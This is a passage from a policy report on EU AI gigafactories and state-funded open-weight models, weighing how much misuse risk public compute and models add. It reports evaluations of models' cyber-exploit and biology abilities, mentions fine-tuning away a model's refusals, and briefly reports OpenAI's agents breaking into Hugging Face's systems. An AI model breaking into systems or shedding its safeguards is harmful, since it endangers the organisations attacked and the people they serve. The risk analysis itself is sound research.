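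The more ambitious claim is that gigafactories will produce European frontier models. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) justified public investment partly by arguing that it would allow the next generation of models to be developed in Europe. A finished 100,000-chip site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 33 days if one developer used the whole site and reached 35% of peak performance. That would give a European developer such as Mistral substantial computing power, if it could afford it. But a developer from outside Europe could rent the same chips, and a model it trained in Finland would still have a non-European owner.

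### Who is bidding

Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that no consortium had submitted a gigafactory bid by late October 2026, three weeks before the original deadline of 12 November. It linked this to a first extension, to 3 December. The absence of early bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because an application can run to 300 pages and companies seldom submit one weeks early, when a competitor might hear of it.

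On 5 November EuroHPC JU moved the Lot 1 deadline again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. EuroHPC JU's official page, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), still gave 3 December as the Lot 2 deadline on 20 November, but the Spanish legal publication El Derecho reports a further move to 30 December to give bidders more time. EuroHPC JU also told consortia to recreate and resubmit anything they had already entered in the online system.

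Lot 1 was delayed because EuroHPC JU cannot select a site, whatever the bid's score, unless the host country has committed its matching share. Eighteen member states, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, have signed the joint purchasing agreement. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria are among the nine that have not. Under EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, states that had not adopted their 2026 budgets could make provisional promises, but had to confirm them six weeks before the deadline, or by 1 October under the original timetable. EAIF warned in March that the timetable would be hard for countries with budgets already under way, and it seems to have been right.

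Spain is one of the most likely bidders in Lot 2. Its consortium brings together the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse. Óscar López, the digital minister, said in October that Spain would host one of the first gigafactories, though he said it during an election campaign and before the consortium had applied.

České Radiokomunikace wants to extend a data centre it is building near Prague. Its partner Bull, a French computer maker, would have the servers assembled with Nvidia chips in the Czech city of Pardubice. A Czech-founded software team at Bull is developing an open-source layer to run on the servers. Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the project, complained to Lupa.cz that yet another unexpected delay did not look professional.

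The Commission plans to choose the winners in early 2027, which will be difficult for any lot that closes in February. A winning consortium then has up to 18 months to open its facility, so one that signs in mid-2027 could still be building at the end of 2028.

### Rules on dangerous capabilities

The risk of proliferation depends partly on whether developers must test models trained at a gigafactory for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and whether they may publish the weights afterwards. The tender's requirements on sovereignty, security and minimum performance do not address either question, and neither do its criteria for judging the quality of bids or the regulation's article on gigafactories.

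EuroHPC JU's security requirements are mostly meant to protect a site and its data from intruders and foreign governments. Operators must screen their users, but the stated concern is the EU's strategic interests and autonomy, not what a user might build. Under the tender, sites should be able to support "dual-use" work, which has both civilian and military applications, and bidders can earn points for isolating and guarding such projects well. Those measures keep outsiders away from sensitive research but don't include assessing whether a project is too dangerous to run.

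The programme refers to safety in general terms. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, AI developed at the gigafactories will follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics. Operators must comply with the AI Act, and the finished services they sell should include "guardrails" that keep a model's behaviour within limits. The Act's duties for the most capable models fall on developers, but the operator of a data centre is in a better position to notice a very large job before it starts. This weakens an argument the Commission could reasonably make, that the Act already deals with dangerous models and a contract for computing time need not repeat it.

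Under the regulation, the EU may give free computing time to European projects that develop "open-frontier" models, chosen through a competition. These models must be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. The regulation's article on gigafactories sets no capability level above which a model would be too dangerous to share in this way. EuroHPC JU's governing board could add such a limit, since it decides the conditions for the EU's computing time. In the example above, that time is less than 5% of the site's total, and the EU would have to write any limit on the rest into its contracts with the operators.

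## State-funded open-weight models

The EU hopes that gigafactories will help Europe train frontier models. States have already funded smaller open-weight models, trained on existing machines, and four of these have detailed technical reports: BLOOM from France, Falcon from Abu Dhabi, Apertus from Switzerland and EuroLLM from a mostly European consortium.

### Four models and the compute behind them

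BLOOM began in France with a public grant of computing time on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the state agency GENCI. Hugging Face and French language researchers started the project, and more than 1,200 people eventually registered to take part. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) explain in *BLOOM* that only well-funded organisations could train large models, and that most of them kept their models private. Outside China, they knew of only one other non-corporate group, EleutherAI, building large language models at the time.

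Abu Dhabi's government owns the Technology Innovation Institute, which built Falcon. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes three models trained on machines rented in Amazon's cloud, the largest with 180 billion weights.

Apertus comes from the Swiss federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) presents two versions, with 8 and 70 billion weights. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model with 22 billion weights from a group of universities and companies. EU research programmes and Portugal's recovery plan paid for part of the work.

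| | BLOOM | Falcon-180B | Apertus-70B | EuroLLM-22B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | November 2022 | November 2023 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| Computers | Jean Zay, 384 GPUs | Amazon's cloud, up to 4,096 GPUs | Alps, up to 4,096 GPUs | EuroHPC supercomputers |
| Training text | 366 billion tokens | 3.5 trillion | 15 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 5.4 × 10^23 |
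| Languages | 46 | Mostly English | 1,811 | 35 |
| Licence for the weights | Free use, with 13 restrictions | "Responsible use" licence | Permissive | Not named in the main text |
| Released besides the weights | Code and 223 of 498 datasets | 600 billion tokens of web text | Code, data scripts, intermediate versions of the models | Code, web text and post-training data |

The compute figures apply the rule of thumb of six operations per weight and token. For BLOOM:

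6 × 176 billion weights × 366 billion tokens ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The reports allow two checks on this rule. BLOOM's training took 1,082,990 chip-hours, and each chip could perform at most 1.56 × 10^14 operations a second, so training cannot have used more than about 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Almazrouei and colleagues report that Falcon-180B used 43,500 petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day. That equals 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches the rule's estimate.

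Falcon was the closest of the four to the frontier. Almazrouei and colleagues repeat an unconfirmed estimate that GPT-4 took four to five times as much compute to train. The Apertus report appeared 22 months later, and the larger Apertus model took only about 1.7 times as much compute as Falcon-180B. If the largest training runs kept growing 4.2-fold a year, they grew about 14-fold over the same period. All four models stayed below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

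Even so, Apertus was a large project for a public machine. Training its 70-billion-weight model would take about 5 million accelerator-hours at 35% of peak speed, equal to a hundred of the 50,000-hour grants that an ordinary research project might win.

### How they compared with the best models

BLOOM was about two years behind when it appeared. On HELM, a set of English tests from Stanford University, it roughly matched the first version of GPT-3, from 2020. Newer models trained mainly on English, including OpenAI's InstructGPT and Meta's OPT, did better. On HumanEval, which asks a model to write short programs, BLOOM solved 15.5% of the problems on the first attempt, compared with 28.8% for OpenAI's specialised coding model, Codex.

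BLOOM was already in training when other researchers showed that developers should use far more text for a model of a given size. The team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which was all it could manage at that stage. Falcon-180B, a model of almost the same size, later used nearly ten times as much text.

Falcon-180B did much better at release. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, it scored 70.6%, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, 86.5% for GPT-4 and 68.9% for the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, the main open rival. Almazrouei and colleagues called it the best open model and one of the three best language models in the world. They note that the wording of a question can change the result on one reading test by 10 to 20 points, and some of these comparisons use scores that other developers published.

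Nobody has made a comparable claim for a state-funded model since. *EuroLLM-22B* compares open models in early 2026, with scores out of 100. The last two columns cover the EU's 24 official languages.

| Model | Developer | MMLU, in English | HumanEval, programming | MMLU, in EU languages | WMT24++, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-22B | EU-funded consortium | 69.8 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 83.9 |
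| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | 67.9 | 44.5 | 61.7 | 76.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Ai2, American non-profit | 80.1 | 87.6 | 68.2 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-3.2-24B | Mistral, French company | 77.3 | 73.6 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta | 84.6 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Google | 80.4 | 73.2 | 75.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Alibaba | 84.0 | 75.0 | 79.9 | 81.8 |

The table includes no closed models. The EuroLLM team ran the tests itself and used other AI models to judge most of the answers. It also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of the models offer, so the results probably understate Qwen's ability. But these choices are unlikely to explain gaps of ten points or more.

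Both public models do much worse than the private ones on knowledge and programming. OLMo is also fully open and does far better in English, so openness is not obviously the cause. On translation, EuroLLM-22B matches the best models.

EuroLLM-22B also beats the much larger Apertus on most tests, with about a twelfth of the training compute. Apertus was ahead before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, so the difference seems to arise there. The EuroLLM team trained its model on millions of answers written by strong Chinese and American open models. The Apertus team removed post-training data whose licences did not permit this use. That legal caution may have reduced its model's performance somewhat, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

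Post-training is also a cheap way to keep a public model current. An improved recipe raised the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM's score on the HumanEval coding benchmark from 35.4 to 50.8, although the team started from a similar rather than identical base model.

These models become outdated quickly. EuroLLM-22B scores about the same on MMLU as Falcon-180B did, with an eighth of the weights and a seventh of the compute, although the two teams ran the test differently. The strongest open models now come from private companies, many of them Chinese. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for coding web interfaces, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

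### Documented data and a legal training set

The public models are better documented than ordinary open-weight models. A hospital worried that patient records ended up in an ordinary model's training data will learn almost nothing from the developer. The BLOOM team published a catalogue of its sources, filtered the text in each language with advice from fluent speakers, and asked some owners, including *Le Monde*, for explicit permission.

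Respecting data owners made BLOOM harder to reproduce. The team could distribute only 223 of its 498 datasets, because licences, privacy risks or agreements with the owners ruled out the rest. Researchers who needed the full collection had to apply for access. Falcon's developers published more text, but it was only about an eighth of the web dataset they had built.

Apertus has the most elaborate answer to this problem. Its developers used only openly available data so that outsiders could collect the same material. In January 2025, Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked websites' robots.txt files, which list the pages that automated programs should leave alone, and applied those restrictions to older copies of the web too.

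The Apertus rule applies a website's objection to AI companies even to text copied before the objection was made. If a newspaper started to block AI companies in 2024, for example, the rule would also exclude its articles from a copy of the web made in 2019. Without the rule, a developer could still use those articles, because the newspaper had not objected when they were copied. The Apertus developers also filtered out toxic text and personal information.

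The rule doesn't protect every owner who objects. A robots.txt file records the wishes of the website's operator, who may not be the author, and another site may carry a copy of the same article. Objections made after January 2025 came too late, because nobody can remove a text from weights that people have already downloaded. The developers designed these filters to meet the AI Act's rules on data, but only regulators and courts can decide whether they do.

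The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training text, using a variant of a method called Goldfish. Normally, a model predicts every token in a passage and the training algorithm corrects each mistake. Goldfish skips the correction for a small share of the tokens, and skips the same ones whenever the passage comes up again, so the model never learns the whole passage by heart. If it has to guess the missing tokens:

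chance of reciting the passage = (chance of guessing one missing token)^(number of missing tokens)

If the method skips one token in 50, a 500-token passage has ten gaps, and a model that guesses each one correctly half the time will recite the whole passage about once in a thousand attempts. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that the method worked even for text the model had seen 128 times, though they also describe cases where it failed.

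They released the training code, the scripts that prepare the data, and versions of the models from different stages of training, so a researcher can find out when a model picked up a stereotype, and perhaps which documents taught it. Few could repeat the whole process, because training even the 8-billion-weight version would take about 570,000 accelerator-hours by the same arithmetic as before, or more than eleven grants of 50,000 hours.

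### What it means to include a language

BLOOM's participants let any group of three or more fluent speakers add a language if they helped choose and prepare the text. The final list included Wolof, Yoruba and Basque.

A model can officially support a language and still handle it poorly. BLOOM's training data contained about 5,400 times as much English as Yoruba, and only 170 kilobytes (about the length of a very short novel) of Chitumbuka, a language of southern Africa. On a translation scale from 0 to 100, BLOOM scored 45.0 from English into French but 1.3 from Swahili into Yoruba. However, it translated Galician well without any Galician training data, because Galician is so close to Portuguese. A small language that is closely related to a widely used one may therefore need less public money than an isolated one.

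Apertus's pre-training text includes 1,811 languages, but its post-training data, which teaches the model to follow instructions, covers only 149. Its developers published training material in Romansh, Switzerland's least-spoken national language, and datasets for African languages.

The table above suggests that private companies have caught up with state-funded models in the EU's official languages. Google's Gemma matches EuroLLM-22B on translation and beats it by ten points on knowledge questions in those languages. The case for public language models is now stronger for a language like Romansh than for an official EU language like Polish. Even for Romansh, a government might achieve more by publishing good data that every developer can use than by training its own model.

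### What the developers tested and restricted

BLOOM's evaluations include tests of bias but none of dangerous capabilities, which was normal in 2022. To prevent misuse, its developers relied on a licence that sets 13 limits on what people may do with the model or anything they make from it, though someone planning a crime has no reason to obey the licence.

Falcon's report evaluates the models as they were after pre-training and leaves alignment, the training that makes a model follow human wishes, to later work. Its four sets of comparisons with other models all measure general ability. The two smaller models are released under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use, while the largest has its own "responsible use" licence.

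The main text of *EuroLLM-22B* reports no dangerous-capability tests or safety benchmarks. This omission is harder to excuse because the report came out in February 2026, after several private developers had added safeguards against biological misuse.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues took more care. They ran safety benchmarks and tried prompts for harm from malicious and misguided use. Another set of prompts covers nine kinds of harm, including enabling dangerous actions and spreading dangerous misinformation. They also report faults in existing safety tools, one of which wrongly marked an answer as toxic. They say that Apertus "should only be deployed after extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". This warning is honest, but it leaves that work to whoever adopts the model, and a town council will not know how to do it.

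The general scores give some indirect evidence. On very difficult graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, EuroLLM-22B scored 26.8% and Apertus-70B 21.4%, while random guessing would give 25%. A model that does no better than chance on such questions is unlikely to be much help to someone designing a pathogen. These scores are a weak substitute for a proper test, though, and they will stop being reassuring once a public model gets better at science.

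### Who pays to run them

Technical reports come out with the model, so they cannot show how many people or public bodies later used it, but they give some idea of what using it would cost. Falcon's smallest model runs on a good laptop, while Falcon-180B typically needs a server with eight large GPUs.

Le Scao and colleagues measured one service that ran BLOOM on 16 GPUs in Google's cloud. At $4 per GPU-hour, a single copy running day and night would cost:

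16 GPUs × 8,760 hours × $4 ≈ $560,000 a year

A busy service would need many copies of BLOOM. These copies cost money to run every year, and a research grant that ends with the model's release leaves nobody to pay for them. BLOOM is thus an early case of the handover to private clouds that Saari and Wu criticise.

The benefits to other developers are easier to trace. Public projects trained people and produced methods that other projects could use, even after the models fell out of date. Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay worked on both BLOOM and Falcon. Guilherme Penedo, who built Falcon's web dataset, later led the work on FineWeb-2, the collection that gave Apertus its 1,811 languages.

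### Falcon and democratic control

Falcon shows that a state can fund an open model without making it democratically accountable. Abu Dhabi, whose research institute built Falcon, is a hereditary monarchy, so residents cannot vote out the government that decides what the institute builds. The first Falcon models were trained mostly on English text, although the UAE's official language is Arabic. The training money also went to Amazon, and AI Now and its allies expect government spending on AI to go to large tech companies.

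Falcon does well on one of the Public AI Network's three requirements, access, because anyone can download it. It does fairly well on permanence, since the government cannot recall the copies, though it could stop paying for new versions. It fails on public control. A start-up in Lyon may not mind, since it can still use the model, but it has to accept whatever the developers chose to include or leave out.

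BLOOM was far more open to participation. Its volunteers wrote an ethical charter, divided the work among 30 working groups and let speakers decide which languages to add. But the volunteers were self-selected, and more came from the United States than from any other country. French taxpayers paid for the computing but had no more influence than anyone else who signed up.

Swiss voters have a stronger claim on Apertus because they elect the parliament that funds the institutes behind it. Most speakers of its 1,811 languages live elsewhere and cannot vote there. Any public model for the whole world will have this problem, which is one argument for having several governments fund it.

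### Europe's next attempt

The EU is now funding a much larger model. In February 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to select one team to train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion weights. The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, and must follow open-science principles and the AI Act.

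In June, the European Commission selected EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* calls it a prestige project.

The prize is small for that ambition. JUPITER can supply about 210 million accelerator-hours a year, and 2.5% of that is roughly 5 million, about what Apertus needed. If all the EuroHPC machines together offer twice as much as JUPITER, the winner could use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A frontier run in 2026 may take about 26 times as much.

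EuroHPC JU encourages a mixture-of-experts design, in which the model uses only some of its weights for each token. If EUROPA's model used all 400 billion weights for each token, its compute would be enough to train on about 5 trillion tokens, a third of the number used to train Apertus. If it used a tenth of them, the same compute would be enough for about 54 trillion. The second design could produce a good model, but it is unlikely to meet the call's aim of outperforming state-of-the-art systems unless the team finds much more efficient methods than its richer competitors or gets a lot of compute elsewhere.

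### Adapting somebody else's model

A government could skip pre-training and fine-tune an existing open model instead. Fine-tuning a model of Apertus's size can take a few dozen accelerator-hours, compared with about 5 million to train Apertus from scratch. The result would probably also be better than a model the government trained itself. Alibaba's Qwen-3-14B, for example, scores ten points higher than the larger EuroLLM-22B on MMLU in the EU's languages.

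A government that builds on an existing open-weight model would give up documented training data and inherit whatever the original developer trained the model to say or avoid. A ministry that wants to summarise planning applications may reasonably accept these drawbacks. The government would also depend on companies that can stop releasing weights, and many of the best open models now come from one country.

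China's government is reconsidering its long support for open-weight models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI but warned about AI's rapid advance in the same speech. Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as banning public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Beijing has also announced draft export controls, which CNAS reads as a possible shift away from open weights.

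Such a ban would not affect models that people have already downloaded. A ministry could keep using its adapted Qwen for years, but it would fall behind organisations that could pay for newer closed models. European developers that depend on foreign models would suffer as well. The EuroLLM team, for example, used Qwen models to write and check synthetic mathematics problems, and included answers from Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama in its post-training data.

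The best remaining argument for training public models that are worse than the free alternatives is that a country that has trained one has engineers, data and tested software, and could carry on if the free releases stopped. The cost is not enormous. At €2.50 per accelerator-hour, the final training run for Apertus-70B would cost about €12.5 million. BLOOM's final run caused only 37% of the project's carbon emissions, and test runs and evaluations caused most of the rest. If computing costs split in the same proportions, a model like Apertus would need about €34 million of computing, plus salaries. That is close to what the US National Science Foundation will spend over five years on NAIRR's operations centre.

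## How much risk public provision adds

Public models that trail the free private ones are hard to justify as products, but they also give a criminal little that is not available elsewhere. The marginal-risk test makes this comparison explicit. It sets what a malicious user could do with a public resource against what the same person could do without it:

added risk = misusers who get access × (chance of success with the resource − chance without it) × harm if they succeed

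Because the middle term is a difference, even a powerful public resource adds nothing if an equally good one is on sale or free to download. Depending on what the government provides, a misuser could instead rent a private machine, use a commercial chatbot, or download the weights of someone else's model.

The test can be too easy to pass. If every developer compares its model with what others have already released, each release makes the next one look harmless, and the small increases in risk that worry Bengio and colleagues add up. The test still suits a single government's decision, because a government controls only its own facilities and releases.

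### Public machines and rented ones

Suppose a private cloud charges €2.50 for an hour on one accelerator, and training reaches 35% of peak speed. Four projects would then cost:

| Project | Accelerator-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens | 33 | €80 |
| A training run as large as AlphaFold's | 80 | €200 |
| An ordinary research grant's worth of computing | 50,000 | €125,000 |
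| The final training run of Kimi K2.5, a leading open model of early 2026 | 4.6 million | €11.5 million |

The last row uses an estimate by Epoch AI that Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Someone who wants to train away an open model's refusals would save about €80 by using a public machine, but would have to describe a project to reviewers and wait for a decision, so few misusers would choose that route. Most criminals could not afford the €11.5 million run, and no facility would overlook a request for 4.6 million free hours.

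Free computing time matters most in the third row. The worrying applicant is a group with the skill to use 50,000 hours and a cover story good enough to pass review, but not the €125,000 to rent them. Such a group could exist, but few would fit this description. Many public programmes also help newcomers with training and code, which the rent doesn't include. For an unskilled group, that help could be more useful than the chips.

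### Public chatbots and commercial ones

A misuser refused by one company's chatbot can try an open model, so a hosted public model would add risk only if it were more useful to misusers than both. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June 2026, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

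Open models are cheap to use as well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the price of long simulated attacks on a company network. A run with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost about $85, while a run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, cost an estimated $1.19 but did not get as far. A free public service offering the same DeepSeek model would save an attacker about a dollar per run, and its operator could record the requests.

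A public host would add more risk if it gave researchers access that ordinary customers cannot buy. CAISI measured the full abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by testing versions without the companies' outer layer of safeguards. A few government testers can reasonably have such access. But if a national research platform extended it to thousands of academics, each account would offer abilities that no open model had, and attackers would have good reason to steal passwords.

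### Released weights and the gap behind closed models

A public model's weights help misusers only if the model is better than the best open model at some dangerous skill. Its developers could in principle build such a model, because the best models are closed. In 2026, several organisations measured how far open models lag behind closed ones.

From January to late May, the best open model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

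This method is generous to open models because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled benchmark results. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI gives two further reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

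AISI tested only GLM-5.2's cyber skills and warned that the results don't show how it compares in other areas, such as biology. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In simulated network attacks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

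| Who measured | Skill | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available each day | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure suggests that the cyber gap may have stopped narrowing, though it comes from a different test. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and open models have not matched them. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but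 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

No state-funded model is near the leading open models, let alone the closed ones. Abu Dhabi's Falcon-40B scored 103.5 on Epoch AI's index in 2023, when GPT-4 scored 126.0. The open model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. On a set of very hard science questions, the publicly funded EuroLLM-22B and Apertus-70B did about as well as random guessing, while CAISI measured 91.4% for the open model GLM-5.2 on a similar test. Anyone able to run either of these public models for misuse could run a far better model for the same money.

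Languages are a possible exception. A model that wrote fluent Romansh when other models could not would help Romansh schools, but also anyone who wanted to defraud Romansh speakers. That is a real added risk, but the harm would be much smaller than in the disasters that worry safety researchers.

### What a model added in the laboratory

Test scores show which model is stronger, but not how much a stronger model helps someone do harm. The best evidence on this in biology comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly split them into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The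 other 76 had only the internet.

For eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together represented the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was completion of all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed them, so the models made no detectable difference to it. AI may have helped in smaller ways. People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference could have been chance, and they got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

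Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model. For the central sequence it estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.32, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Applied to the 6.6% who succeeded without AI, that is:

6.6% × 1.32 ≈ 8.7%

6.6% × 2.35 ≈ 15.5%

The result is therefore consistent both with AI giving no help and with AI more than doubling the success rate. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The team had expected success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

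Models have improved since mid-2025, and the trial provides no evidence about experts. Homeland Security Newswire reports that the research organisations SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave wrong advice, so lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. Newer models may make fewer mistakes and might therefore have helped more.

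The trial's age matters less for public provision, however, because the models it tested are still far stronger than any state-funded model. It also compared people who had AI with people who had none, whereas a government needs to know how much one more model would help somebody who already has the others. If the strongest models of 2025 gave novices only a modest advantage, EuroLLM or Apertus would add even less.

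### Why developers are more worried

Computer-based tests have produced more alarming results than the laboratory did. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models beat the institute's PhD-level standard by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology.

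These results are compatible with the trial. A novice can pass an AI's correct answer on to an examiner without understanding it, but must understand it to fix a failed experiment. A trained biologist could do both, so the tests on paper may better indicate how much AI helps experts.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, finds that developers now describe a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern in reports on their own models. This is a judgement about what could happen, and developers have reasons to be cautious even when the evidence is thin.

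Companies have limited the cyber capabilities they release. Anthropic has given Mythos Preview only to selected organisations for defensive work, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (November 2026). Tencent reduced the offensive abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both were also responding to signals from the Chinese government, so their decisions were not purely technical assessments.

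A year earlier, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) had argued that there was little evidence that open models materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, thought the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages and that other defences still worked, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order. The trial supports him on biology, at least for novices.

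His argument has held up less well in cybersecurity. Ding and Anderson report that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

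Attackers already have GLM and DeepSeek, so a government that published a weaker model would not improve their chances. Private open releases may well have increased cybersecurity risk, but so far public ones have not done so noticeably.

### Biological models and fine-tuning

The strongest case that public provision adds risk concerns specialised models, which a modest grant is enough to train. The protein designer David Baker's group received 5,000 hours from NAIRR, which on chips like JUPITER's would provide about 60 times the compute that AlphaFold needed. A team could also use a small grant to fine-tune a general open model on biological data. The result could beat every other open model in one narrow field, while its low general scores would make it look safer than it was.

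Scientists have trained biological models on public machines for years. A team led from Munich trained ProtTrans, a family of protein models, partly on Summit at Oak Ridge, and anyone can download the weights. In 2022 a team led from Argonne National Laboratory trained GenSLMs, models of genetic sequences, on the laboratory's Polaris supercomputer and adapted them to coronavirus genomes to recognise worrying variants early. Work like this is valuable for public health, but the ability to recognise a dangerous variant is close to what could help someone design one.

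The marginal-risk test weakens this case in one respect, since a misuser can rent €200 worth of computing anyway. Data and expertise are harder to buy, so a public programme adds more risk by supplying carefully prepared data on dangerous pathogens, or specialists who can get a difficult model to work, than by supplying chips.

Public provision may also add risk by requiring open results, as NAIRR does. Suppose an experienced laboratory is granted computing time to build a model that predicts how mutations affect a virus. The programme's reviewers may have good grounds to trust the laboratory, but if it publishes the weights, people whom nobody reviewed will have them too. This openness benefits the public for most research, but for a few biological models it could do more harm than the computing time.

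Developers of such models can leave dangerous data out of the training set. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the large genome model, which was released in 2025. This safeguard works best if the developer keeps the weights private, because anyone with the missing data could fine-tune a published model on it. Filtering still makes misuse harder, and public funders could require it without closing their facilities to biologists.

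How much these models would help an attacker remains uncertain. Hong and colleagues studied novices using general chatbots, while a model of viral mutations would mostly help people who already knew how to use its predictions. They also point out that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences and planning experiments. The best trial is therefore least informative about experts using specialised tools.

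### What could change the answer

Computing power explains less of the gap between public models and the leading open ones than it might seem. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than the larger version of Apertus. JUPITER could do that much computing in about eight days. Kimi's Chinese developers got a far better model from it, presumably through better data, methods and post-training, and after many experiments that the estimate leaves out. A public team that acquired the same skills could catch up on machines that Europe already has.

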